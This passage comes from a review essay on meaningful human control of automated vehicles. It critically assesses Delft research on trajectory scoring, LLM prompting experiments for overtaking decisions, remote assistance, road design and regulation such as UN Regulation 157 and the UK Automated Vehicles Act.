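Adding the tracking and tracing scores also lets a car with 1.9 on tracking and 0 on tracing outrank one with 1.2 and 0.6, even though tracing is supposed to be a necessary condition. Calvert and Mecacci admit that adding the conditions with equal weight is arbitrary and that they know of no evidence for or against it. They multiply Knowledge by Capacity because each is irrelevant without the other, and the same argument would justify multiplying Tracking by Tracing.

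They also acknowledge that they adjusted the constants from arbitrary starting points until the model was stable. They chose the two reasons themselves, and left out law and social norms because they considered them too complex. The paper shows that engineers can express control as a formula and build a car that maximises it, but its numbers are not evidence about any real car.

### Asking experts for the reasons

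Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, looked for a less arbitrary list of reasons by interviewing 18 of the 35 experts they invited. Suryana's order of priority, which puts the cyclist's safety above the law, is based on these interviews. Twelve of the interviewees were academics and six came from industry. They worked in the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, in fields including route and manoeuvre planning, safety testing, human factors, ethics and law.

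The interviewers first asked what automated vehicles should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects matter. In the answers, the researchers separated what the car should do from the reason for doing it. For example, slowing down near pedestrians is a behaviour, and protecting vulnerable people is the reason for it. They sorted the reasons into 13 kinds:

- safety, legal compliance and fairness
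- efficiency, comfort and environmental responsibility
- behaviour that others see as legitimate, adaptation to local customs, and acceptance by users and the public
- managing interactions with other road users
- continuous control, the vigilance of driver and system, and well-timed handovers

For each kind of reason, they recorded whose it was and where it belonged on the proximity scale. Legal compliance appears at several levels. Lawmakers want cars to follow the rules, other road users want a car to behave like a predictable "good driver", and designers have to make it record any red light it runs.

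The list is broader than the two reasons of 2020, but parts of it have weak support. Five of the 13 kinds of reason come from only one expert each, and three experts supplied all five. The study is also meant to be about normative reasons, but interviews can show only what experts believe to be justified. The researchers did not interview people as cyclists, passengers or legislators, though the list assigns reasons to all three groups.

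The experts then watched a video adapted from a real incident in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist. In the video, the car is following a cyclist riding at half its speed, and its passenger has an important meeting. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The interviewers asked what the people on the road would do next and why.

This question called for a prediction, and most experts gave one. Some said the car would obey the rules and stay behind the cyclist, and others said the driver would lose patience and take over. A smaller group also said what the car *should* do. The study describes six experts who thought it should overtake and one, the only specialist in law, who thought it should stay behind. Those in favour of overtaking argued that a car close behind makes a cyclist uneasy, that slow traffic tempts other drivers into taking risks, and that passengers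 will not accept an overcautious car.

Experts sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same reason. One cited safety as a reason to stay behind, because overtaking is risky, and another cited it as a reason to overtake, because blocking traffic is risky too. The experts also had different cases in mind. One assumed British rules, under which, he said, a driver may overtake a cyclist travelling at less than 10 mph.

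The researchers derived the order of priority from these answers and based guidelines on it. Obeying the law remains the default. Where strict obedience would sacrifice something like comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do the practical thing, provided it stays fully safe and departs from the law only within tight limits.

The researchers inferred these guidelines from which reasons the experts mentioned, how often, and in what combinations. In their questionnaire, they also asked the experts to rank the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker by importance, but they left those answers for later work. The rankings would have helped with the next step, giving each of these people a weight.

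### Scoring a trajectory

A car's planning software typically compares several possible trajectories, meaning paths with a position and speed for each moment. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score each trajectory by how well it serves the reasons of the people it affects:

S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ × Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(T)

S(T) is the score of trajectory T, i stands for a person, and j stands for one of that person's reasons. Fᵢⱼ(T) measures how well the trajectory satisfies that reason, from 0 to 1, averaged over the manoeuvre. The weight αᵢⱼ is the reason's importance to that person, and the weight wᵢ is the person's importance. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, as do each person's weights αᵢⱼ. The factor B(w) lowers the score when the weights wᵢ are unequal.

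The test scene is again a car behind a cyclist at a solid line, this time on a rural road with lanes 3.5 metres wide. The cyclist rides at 5 km/h, the limit is 30 km/h and nothing is coming the other way. The researchers included three people, gave each a single reason, and weighted them equally.

| Person | Full score (1) if | Otherwise, score at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The car stays on its side of the line | e^(−0.2 × metres over the line) |
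| Driver | He has not followed the cyclist for longer than he tolerates | e^(−0.2 × seconds beyond that) |
| Cyclist | The car keeps its distance | e^(−0.2 × metres too close) × e^(−0.2 × seconds followed too long) |

The planner offered four trajectories: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving more weight to the cyclist favoured the large gap, and giving more weight to the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which trajectory scored highest.

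The equal weights rest on an unstated judgement about what matters. Because every formula uses the constant 0.2, one metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score as much as one second of extra waiting lowers the driver's. If the car were 3.5 metres over the line, the full width of the oncoming lane, the policymaker's score at that moment would still be 0.50, while a driver who had waited ten seconds too long would score 0.14. Likewise, being one metre too close to the cyclist counts the same as following him for one second too long. The researchers cite evidence that drivers grow impatient and that cyclists dislike having a car behind them, which supports the shape of the curves. They do not justify treating one metre as equal to one second, although this choice affects the result.

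The method therefore chose the smallest gap to the cyclist, although the same group's order of priority puts safety first. A weighted sum cannot give safety that priority, because enough time saved can always outweigh a metre less clearance. The designers could instead reject every trajectory that passes too close and score only the rest.

The researchers acknowledge one of these problems. Their formula treats obeying the law as a matter of degree, but a police officer, for example, may see it as yes or no. They also say that their method does not determine which weights are ethically right.

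### The balance factor

B(w) is supposed to stop a designer from ignoring somebody. It equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero. For three people, the formula is

B = (1 − R/0.577) × the smallest weight/(1/3)

where R is the root-mean-square difference between the actual weights and one third. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, R is 0.189 and B is 0.67 × 0.6, or about 0.40. The paper gives 0.487 for this example, which does not follow from its own formula.

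A more important limitation is that B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four trajectories' scores by the same number and cannot change which one scores highest. If a designer gives the cyclist a weight of 0.01, every score falls sharply, but the car chooses the same trajectory as it would without B. If the weight is zero, all four trajectories score zero and the method cannot choose between them. B would protect the cyclist only if somebody compared different sets of weights or an authority required a minimum score.

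### A supervisor above the planner

Suryana and his colleagues also use scores of this kind while the car is driving. Their earlier supervision framework, as they describe it, leaves the ordinary planner in charge and monitors how well the car's behaviour serves the people affected. If the score falls below 0.7, the system generates alternative trajectories, and the scoring method compares them.

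Suppose the car stays behind the cyclist, and the driver and cyclist run out of patience at the same moment. The policymaker's score remains 1. Three seconds later, the driver's and cyclist's scores have each fallen to 0.55, which brings the average just below 0.7, so the supervisor intervenes. With a threshold of 0.5, it would wait about seven seconds. The threshold therefore matters as much as the weights, but the paper on trajectories does not explain why it is 0.7.

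A supervisor does more for tracking than a score calculated after the event. If the cyclist turns off the road, the scores change, and the car's choice can change with them. The car therefore has some of the counterfactual responses that tracking requires, but only to the reasons its designers wrote down. None of the three formulas in the test scene refers to oncoming traffic, so the three overtaking trajectories would score the same with a lorry approaching as on an empty road. The car would be safe only if the underlying planner had already ruled those trajectories out.

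The method could also help with tracing. Because the weights are on record, an investigator could see that somebody had given the cyclist a third of the total, and could ask who and why. The researchers suggest that authorities could use the scores to approve vehicles without seeing the manufacturer's source code. They also suggest inferring the possible weights from a trajectory, but many different weights lead to the same choice, so this would give a range of weights at best. Neither use establishes that the person who set the weights understood how they would affect the car's behaviour.

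### Why end-to-end systems are harder to check

A supervisor of this kind is easiest to add to a modular driving system, in which separate parts detect objects, locate the car, plan trajectories and steer. Engineers can inspect what each part passes to the next. After a near miss with a cyclist, they can check separately whether the software detected the cyclist and whether the planner left enough room.

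An end-to-end system uses one neural network to turn camera images directly into driving actions. It has no intermediate result that engineers can read as "cyclist" or match to a reason such as the cyclist's safety. They can see that the car passed too close, but not whether it failed to detect the cyclist or gave the cyclist's safety too little weight. Suryana and colleagues say their scoring also works for end-to-end planners because it needs only a trajectory. The scoring can be used to judge what the car did, but engineers can't tell from one trajectory what the network was responding to.

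Some newer systems can explain their decisions in words, including vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *CARE-Drive* cites evidence that such explanations can be rationalisations that played no part in the decision. The explanation may be that the car stayed behind for the cyclist's safety, when it would have stayed behind anyway. Engineers who can neither read the intermediate steps nor trust the explanation have to change the input and see whether the decision changes, which is also what the tracking condition calls for.

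### Changing the prompt

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues again used the case of the cyclist and the solid line. They gave a model a picture from a driving simulator and a written description of the scene, and asked whether the car should overtake or stay behind. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They left out newer models because of cost and limited access.

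They first compared answers with and without human reasons in the prompt. The reasons were the 13 kinds from the expert interviews, with an instruction to put the avoidance of physical harm first and weigh the others against each other. The researchers also varied how they told the model to think. It could answer directly, reason step by step, or examine overtaking and staying behind as two separate branches. They ran each combination 30 times. This table shows how often each model chose to overtake in the scene with an empty opposite lane:

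| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human reasons, any way of thinking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human reasons, direct answer | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Human reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Human reasons, two branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, every model obeyed the solid line in every run, but with them GPT-4.1 overtook in up to 30 of 30 runs. Adding the reasons clearly changed the model's decisions, not just its explanations.

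However, the researchers always supplied all 13 reasons together. They did not try removing just one, such as the cyclist's comfort, or reversing the order of priority, so the experiment cannot show which reasons made the difference. They also did not try an equally long text about something irrelevant, which might have had the same effect.

The researchers then selected GPT-4.1 with two branches because it agreed most consistently with the experts. The paper says that a clear majority of experts recommended overtaking, but the interview study reports that only six of the 18 said the car should overtake, though just one said the opposite. Those experts were also considering an empty opposite lane. The researchers nevertheless applied the same verdict to answers about a scene with an oncoming car, and counted a high rate of overtaking there as agreement with the experts.

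The results across scenes are hard to reconcile with a model that puts safety first:

| Scene | Overtook, unlimited explanation | Overtook, explanation of a few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Empty opposite lane | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision | 93% | 0% |
| Empty opposite lane, vehicle behind | 40% | 3% |

With unlimited explanations, the model overtook more often when a car was coming than when the lane was empty. This is the opposite of what one would hope for, though with 30 runs per scene it could be chance. The instruction about length had a much larger effect, changing the decision in almost every run with an oncoming car.

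### Which changes made a difference

In the main experiment, the researchers kept the picture of the oncoming car and varied the written description, changing the time to collision, whether a vehicle was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and how long the car had been following the cyclist. They again varied the length of the explanation. This produced 120 combinations, each run 30 times. They used the answers to estimate how each change affected the chance of overtaking, compared with a baseline of the shortest time to collision, no vehicle behind, no hurry, 12 seconds of following and no limit on length.

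| Change from the baseline | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Time to collision 8.5 seconds instead of 1.7 | 74.3% |
| Vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| Explanation of a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model's response to time to collision is the best evidence of tracking in this group of studies, because the researchers changed only this fact, which bears on safety, and the decision changed in the right direction. The model's response to following time failed by the study's own standard. Experts had said that a car close behind makes a cyclist uneasy, and the prompt told the model to consider comfort, but doubling the following time made no significant difference.

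The researchers expected the model to overtake more readily when the passenger was in a hurry, but it did so less readily. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a cautious human driver might also distrust haste. But nobody could have predicted the model's response from the list of reasons.

The length of the explanation is no reason for or against overtaking, yet it had the largest effect on the model's decision. The study estimates that, with a time to collision of 8.5 seconds and a vehicle behind, the model would overtake about 92% of the time if it could write at length and about 14% if it had to be brief. Its decision partly tracked something irrelevant, as the husky classifier tracked snow. This effect also makes the earlier comparison of prompts harder to interpret, because the paper describes those runs as allowing unlimited explanations in one place and as requiring short ones in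 another.

The model took roughly 17 to 20 seconds to answer with unlimited explanations and about 4 to 5 seconds with short ones. A real car could hardly use the unlimited explanations, because a gap in traffic will have changed after 20 seconds. When the researchers connected the model to a car in the simulator, they used short explanations. The car overtook when the lane was empty and stayed behind when a car was coming. This looks sensible, but with short explanations the model almost never overtook in oncoming traffic, however large the gap.

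The experiment also did not test an end-to-end car. The researchers told the model the speeds, the distances and the time to collision, and the vehicle behind appeared only in the text. A car that had to work all this out from its cameras could fail earlier, by not detecting the cyclist at all. The solid line was in every scene, so the study does not show whether the model would overtake more readily where the law allowed it.

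*CARE-Drive* covers only tracking, but tests like these could also help to meet the tracing condition. Before the experiment, even the people who wrote the prompt were wrong about the effect of the hurried passenger. A safety manager who had run the tests would know about that effect and the effect of short answers, and could be answerable for putting the model on the road. That knowledge would apply only to the version tested. With the same reasons and the same step-by-step instruction, GPT-4.1 overtook in all 30 runs and GPT-4.1 nano in 8 of 30. A manufacturer that replaced one model with the other would have to run the tests again before anyone there could claim to understand the car.

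## Control exercised through roads, regulators and remote staff

Many people who never sit in an automated car influence how it drives, including the engineers who choose its software, the officials who approve it and the planners who design the road. On the Delft account, they can control the car if it responds to their reasons and somebody satisfies the tracing condition. Calvert, Johnsen and George give an example in *Automated Vehicles*, a plain-language paper for manufacturers and authorities. If a car model's sensors work badly in low light, its designers can limit the operational design domain to daylight, and lawmakers can forbid anyone to use the automation outside that domain. The car then responds to everyone's reason to avoid hurting people, even if nobody in the car is thinking about it.

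Human reasons control an automated car only if they affect its behaviour. In 2016, Tesla restricted where drivers could use Autopilot, but the software did not enforce the restriction. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) therefore adds a vehicle layer and an infrastructure layer to the proximity scale. People hold the reasons, and road markings, traffic signals, software limits and control centres put them into effect.

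### Separate lanes

Road designers can also remove the situations that cars handle badly. Automated metros are the best-established example of this approach. In 2018, 64 fully automated metros were running in 42 cities. Walls and fences keep other traffic and people off the tracks, some stations have doors between the platform and the train, and staff in central control rooms monitor operations continuously. Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident on these lines caused primarily by a failure of the automation, but they add that systematic data on minor incidents are scarce.

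A lane that keeps out pedestrians, cyclists and crossing traffic would do something similar for cars. A blind spot for crossing trucks, like the Florida car's, matters much less on a road that trucks cannot cross. Such a road improves the sociotechnical system without changing the car, because its designers have dealt with a reason that the car cannot respond to.

Separate lanes protect automated cars from surprises only while other traffic, people and animals stay out. A deer can jump a fence, and a driver whose car has broken down may walk along the lane. Metros deal with such intrusions through constant monitoring and heavy investment, and they run on rails with far fewer vehicles than a motorway. Separate lanes also take up space that cities may not have, and their barriers may force pedestrians to make long detours. Most city streets will therefore continue to mix automated cars with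 other road users.

### Three strategies for mixed traffic

In mixed traffic, people and automated cars often wrongly predict each other's actions. A pedestrian may step into the road expecting a car to stop when it will not. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always brake, some may exploit this by crossing wherever they like or holding up traffic for fun.

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) examines three strategies that the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids identified for traffic that mixes automated and human-driven cars. The paper extends the strategies to pedestrians and cyclists and lists the values that each strategy damages.

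| Strategy | What changes | Values at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Automated cars drive more like people, which includes bending some rules | Safety, democracy, accountability and responsibility |
| Lawfulness | People behave more like automated cars, with the help of speed limiters, alcohol locks or wearable alarms | Autonomy, dignity, freedom, justice, privacy |
| Operational control | Cars stay partly automated and leave difficult situations to the driver | Innovation, safety, productivity and leisure |

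Programming cars to imitate human drivers can have practical benefits. A car that keeps strictly to the speed limit may provoke the driver behind into overtaking dangerously, and a car that revs or edges forward may discourage pedestrians from loitering in front of it. But if engineers program cars to speed wherever people usually speed, they in effect change a democratically made law. Human drivers can sometimes justify breaking a rule, but only if they do so to avoid a substantial risk, break it no more than necessary and can explain themselves to a court. A car that copies common speeding does not meet these conditions, because it responds to how often people break the rule and not to whether they had a good reason.

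Lawfulness puts the burden on other road users. For example, a pedestrian's wearable device could buzz when they are about to step in front of a car. To work well, the device would probably have to be compulsory, and it would collect detailed data on where people walk. Pedestrians and cyclists did not choose to share the road with automated cars, so Mecacci and colleagues think it may be unfair to make them adapt. They cite a European Commission expert group, which held that automated cars should adapt to vulnerable road users.

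Operational control brings back the problems of handovers. Manufacturers could also use it to shift responsibility to drivers through contracts that require constant monitoring in conditions where hardly anyone can keep it up.

Mecacci and colleagues argue that these problems arise because somebody lacks meaningful human control. Under imitation, legislators lose control of the rules to engineers. Under lawfulness, road users lose control of their own behaviour to the state or to designers. Under operational control, the driver has his hands on the wheel but may be unable to do what his role demands. A lack of control best explains the problems for democracy and autonomy. It does not explain the loss of leisure, since a driver who has to watch the road loses his free time because people rely on him for control, even if he is good at the job.

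### The zebra crossing

Their alternative is to design the whole traffic system for meaningful human control, which they illustrate with a zebra crossing. They sort the people involved into four levels:

1. pedestrians and other vulnerable road users
2. drivers and passengers
3. the vehicle's designers
4. the road authority, which represents the law and society's values

Drivers and pedestrians are about equally close to what happens at the crossing. The researchers put pedestrians at level 1 because they are more vulnerable and suffer more when they lack control, so the order reflects a moral choice as well as proximity.

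The paper's rule for choosing whose reasons to follow is confusingly worded, but it seems to mean that the system should respond to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of every higher level, ignoring any higher level that itself conflicts with the levels above it. When a pedestrian crosses lawfully, the traffic stops. If a driver tries to carry on, the car rejects his input. If a pedestrian stands on the crossing to hold up traffic, her reasons conflict with the law, so the system responds to the drivers' reasons instead. They can honk, steer carefully around her or leave the decision to the car, but they cannot run her over, because the road authority's reasons protect her throughout.

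On this reading, the rule fixes a flaw in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule algorithm, in which a driver's plan could still prevent him from braking for a child even after the plan had been overridden. Under the rule, a hurried driver who will not stop for a pedestrian is in conflict with the law, so his reasons no longer count against the pedestrian's.

Mecacci and colleagues suggest that the system might allow some speeding, for the sake of drivers' freedom, where the risk to safety is small. But a driver who exceeds the limit is out of line with the road authority, so under the rule the system should take control away from him. If the authority accepts faster driving, it should raise the limit. If it does not, designers who allow speeding have overruled it, which is the democratic objection to imitation.

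The system would also need to identify why people act as they do. Someone standing still on a crossing may be a prankster, but may also be lost or having a heart attack. The authors accept that the technology would have to detect when somebody stops responding to other people's reasons, and they think clever physical design could do much of this without very advanced AI. Traffic lights already do some of it by giving pedestrians and drivers a turn each, whatever their motives.

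The tracing condition causes the most trouble. The authors want designers to ensure that the system never responds to the reasons of people who do not meet this condition, and they suggest educating pedestrians about automated traffic. Taken literally, this would prevent a car from responding to a five-year-old who wants to cross, since she understands neither the car nor her responsibility. The car should obviously still stop. The sensible reading is that it stops because of the road authority's reasons, which protect everyone. The child then benefits from other people's control without having any herself, so pedestrians do not all have to qualify as controllers for cars to protect them.

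### Two ways of updating a system

Rules and designs also need to change when they prove wrong. Calvert and colleagues distinguish two ways in which human control over a vehicle can improve:

- Implicit proximal updating happens inside the vehicle. A driver or a self-learning car has a near miss, for example, and afterwards keeps a larger distance from the car in front.
- Explicit distal updating happens when someone outside the vehicle decides to change it or its driver, for instance through a software update, a recall or a training course.

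They think manufacturers and governments have the most power to make deliberate changes. A manufacturer should bring the car's reasons as close as possible to human reasons and add a safety buffer, such as extra time for a handover or a request for the driver to confirm a manoeuvre. They write this as an equation, but it can't be used for calculation because neither set of reasons is a quantity.

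The first of three cases illustrating the distinction involves video games. At the end of 2020, Tesla changed its software to let people play games on the central screen while the car was moving. Tesla said the games were for passengers, but nothing stopped drivers from playing. In late 2021, after media reports, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and Tesla locked the games in moving cars within about a week. In the same year, Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet programmes while being driven. It reported itself to the regulator and recalled the cars. Both companies made an explicit distal update, but Tesla did so only under public pressure, about a year after it had introduced the problem. Neither update made supervision less boring, so drivers still had a reason to look for other distractions.

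The driver training case concerns people who overestimate what their cars can do. In a 2020 study by Shaw and colleagues, drivers who had only read a manual took almost ten times as long to give the road their full attention when needed as drivers who had received special training. Training is an explicit update to the driver, and Calvert and colleagues suggest a short course and a mock exam for anyone who buys such a car. They also describe a General Motors patent application for a car that monitors and coaches its driver during ordinary trips.

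Engineers usually train self-learning cars towards narrow technical goals, such as detecting objects accurately. Calvert and colleagues warn that a system can reach its goal and still act against human reasons, and they want designers to build those reasons into the goals.

Learning from experience can increase control, but it can also reduce it. Each uneventful trip gives the driver another reason to relax. If a car changes its own behaviour after each near miss, earlier safety tests become less informative, and possibly nobody has examined the change. An explicit update is easier to trace because somebody decided to make it, but it helps the driver understand the car only if the manufacturer tells them about it.

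### A general framework and a list of failings

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, turns these ideas into a method for any autonomous system. He reviewed work on weapons, driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and arrived at nine principles. Most restate earlier Delft ideas, including tracking, tracing and the two kinds of updating. He adds redundancy, meaning a backup in case part of the system fails, which he notes was missing from the theory of meaningful human control.

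To apply the framework, a designer first lists the parts of the system and the people around it, from the user to society as a whole. The designer then works out who can affect the machine directly, who can affect it from a distance, how control runs from each person to the machine, and how the machine responds to their reasons. Calvert places a remote supervisor on the boundary between proximal and distal control, because the supervisor is far away but can immediately affect what the machine does.

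The framework helps a designer notice that someone is missing, such as a backup for an inattentive driver. It does not specify how much control is enough, and Calvert does not cover the technical side of tracking. He illustrates the method with a sketch of software that diagnoses patients, but does not test it on a working system.

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) examines current cars through a workshop at Delft with 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government. The participants agreed that drivers at SAE levels 2 and 3 often lack meaningful control. Drivers trust the automation too much, do not know its limits and are sometimes unaware of which mode the car is in. The participants also thought that manufacturers overstate what their cars can do, that cars lack backups for human failure,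 and that commercial competition is moving faster than regulation. They expected new types of accident, because human drivers are not used to cars that follow every rule.

They asked for three main remedies:

- Governments, manufacturers and researchers should form learning communities around particular uses, such as trucking or public transport.
- Drivers should have repeated assessments instead of a single driving test, with training in modules or simulators as the software changes.
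- Authorities should certify cars continuously and check software updates as well as hardware.

This list rests on the agreement of a small invited group, which did not rank the problems. Calvert and Zgonnikov note that the statements do not necessarily match their own views. The interviews with Tesla drivers and the research on take-over times independently support the complaints about drivers. The paper describes the driver at level 3 as supervising and staying vigilant at all times, which SAE does not require.

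Continuous certification is the most promising remedy, because approval of one version of a car's software is little evidence about the next, as the tests with GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions suggest. Repeatedly assessing drivers would correct misunderstandings, but it would not make it much easier to watch a machine that rarely fails. Calvert and Zgonnikov conclude that authorities can no longer assess drivers and vehicles separately.

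### From a driver in control to an approved system

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Under Article 34 *bis*, an amendment that took effect in July 2022, a car meets the requirement for a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. The amendment applies only within the country that has those rules. The convention therefore no longer requires such a car to have a person who can steer, and each country can decide whether anyone else must be in control.

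UN vehicle regulations and national laws fill part of that space.

| Rule | What it covers | Who must act when the automation reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 | Automated lane keeping at level 3 | The driver, after a request; otherwise the car stops itself |
| UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024 | Driver assistance at level 2 | The driver, who must stay engaged throughout |
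| German law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021 | Driverless vehicles in approved operating areas | The car, with a human technical supervisor |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024 | Cars that the government authorises as self-driving | The person in charge, after a request, or a licensed operator if there is no such person |

Regulation 157 comes closest to what Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted from the Tesla in Florida. It limits automated lane keeping to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, relying on infrastructure to remove hard situations. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a manoeuvre that minimises risk, ordinarily no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Some drivers need longer than that to understand the surrounding traffic, but the car must keep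 driving in the meantime, which closes the control gap.

Regulation 171 covers cars more like the one in Florida. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if the driver is not. This partly meets the NTSB's 2017 request, but the regulation still relies on the kind of supervision that the workshop participants thought people do badly.

Under the UK act, the person in the car is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives while an authorised system is driving. A company is instead responsible to the regulator for the car's safety. The cars are meant to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Most of the scheme depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

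None of these rules uses meaningful human control as a test, and they only partly satisfy the tracing condition. A company can pay a fine or lose its authorisation, but tracing requires a human being who understands the system. The UK act has a limited equivalent in that a company must be able to name an individual who is responsible for the safety information it supplies and who may commit an offence if that information is false. This duty concerns honesty towards the authorities, so someone could fulfil it without having any say in how the car drives.

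German law gives a more active role to a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person with suitable qualifications. The supervisor can switch off the vehicle's automation remotely and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. According to *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), this kind of assistance was the only form of remote operation that German law allowed on public roads at the time.

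### Who controls a driverless taxi?

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it is a test of whether control from outside the car can be enough. The passenger chooses a destination, which gives her only loose control, like that of someone on a train. When the car gets stuck, it can signal a person in a control centre for help.

Remote staff may do one of two jobs. In remote driving, a person drives the car from a distance, and *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) treats continuous monitoring as a necessary part of the task. In remote assistance, the car continues to drive itself and a person supplies information or advice. The distinction depends on how the person and the vehicle divide the work of processing information, not on the equipment the person uses.

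SAE defines remote assistance as helping a driverless vehicle continue its trip when it meets a situation that its automation cannot manage. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the American companies Waymo and Zoox as examples. Judging by public presentations of such services, the automation usually stays active while a remote operator marks waypoints or gives other instructions with a mouse and keyboard. The car follows this advice but still handles the basic driving.

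Calvert and colleagues describe how remote staff could support tracking. In their example, double-parked cars block a street, and an automated car will not cross the solid line to get past them. Staff in a traffic management centre look at the scene and permit the car to cross this once. The car can then break a rigid rule for a good reason, and a person has made the exception. This avoids the main objection to imitation, since no engineer has given every car general permission to break the rule.

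The car and its remote operator may also disagree. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of an interface for giving remote commands, contrasts two situations. If an animal blocks the lane, the operator should be able to override the car's refusal to cross a solid line. If the operator guides the car towards a wall, the car should refuse. German law similarly requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and not to carry it out if it would endanger people.

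The weak point of remote assistance is that the car has to recognise that it needs help. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). It carried out this routine manoeuvre without waiting for advice from remote staff, who had no useful opportunity to stop it. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles to correct software that could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay where it was.

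A driver would probably have got out to look. Calvert and colleagues cite a similar finding about shipping. Researchers who reviewed 100 accidents judged that crewless ships would run aground less often, but that the consequences would be worse because nobody on board could deal with them. Remote staff are a much poorer backup when a car misjudges a situation than when it recognises one as difficult, because the misjudgement that causes the danger also prevents the call for help.

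Whether anyone satisfies the tracing condition depends on which decision is in question.

| Person | Understanding of the car | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Little | None for how it drives |
| Remote assistant | How it responds to advice | The advice given |
| Safety manager at the operator | Test results, incidents and known limits | How the service runs, if the company has given her that role |

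A trained remote assistant who lets a car cross a solid line can satisfy the tracing condition for that decision, because he knows what he is allowing and that he will have to answer for it. He cannot satisfy it for a crash in which the car never sent him a request. Blaming him for that crash would give him more responsibility than he is able to meet. The same applies if he has only a narrow camera view, or too many requests to consider each one properly.

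For everything else, the best candidate is someone at the company who knows the car's limits and can keep it off the road. This person is in one respect easier to find at a driverless service, because the company can't assume, as the maker of a level 2 car can, that a driver will deal with those limits. But the company can still divide the work so that the engineers who know the limits have no say over deployment, and the managers who decide on deployment never hear about them. A regulator could check for this by asking who approved the latest software release, what that person knew about its failures, and whether they had the power to refuse.

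## Does the account hold outside weapons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote the same two conditions, tracking and tracing, for a commander who orders an attack and a safety manager who can keep a fleet of taxis off the road, though their jobs are very different. They expected the relevant reasons to change with the setting, so a car may satisfy tracking even if it could never comply with the laws of armed conflict. But weapons and cars also differ in ways that make the conditions easier or harder to meet.

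### Weapons and cars compared

| | Autonomous weapons | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | People intend it, and the law limits whom they may harm | Almost nobody wants it |
| People involved | A commander, with staff and superiors | Drivers, engineers, managers, road authorities and legislators, with no common superior |
| Rules | The law of armed conflict | Traffic law and some unwritten conventions |
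| What people decide on | A single attack | Driving that goes on for hours |
| Objection in principle | Machines should never decide to kill | No clear counterpart |

A weapon can do exactly what its user wants and still cause wrongful harm, as in the commander's unlawful attack. When a car hits someone, it has nearly always done something nobody wanted. The awkward case, where a system carries out a bad purpose, is therefore rarer on the road, although a driver who sets his car to speed through a town is an example.

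Blame is harder to establish for accidents than for intended harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, whereas civil liability may require only a fairly simple causal connection. After a traffic accident, a court can often award the victims compensation without finding anybody guilty of a crime. Compensation is a poor substitute for a trial when soldiers have killed civilians, so a gap in culpability is a more serious problem in war.

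Control over a weapon, like control over an automated car, can involve several people. Santoni de Sio and colleagues observe that accounts of control over weapons mostly set standards for one designated operator, such as a commander. But a general also relies on the staff who monitor a weapon and could switch it off. The more important difference is that an army has a hierarchy that settles before an attack who will answer for it, and traffic mostly lacks one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that others can fairly hold a person responsible partly because of that person's position in a recognised system of duties. Traffic law gives drivers such a position, but with a driverless taxi an assessor must first find out whether the company has given it to anyone. This makes the tracing condition harder to satisfy in driving than in war.

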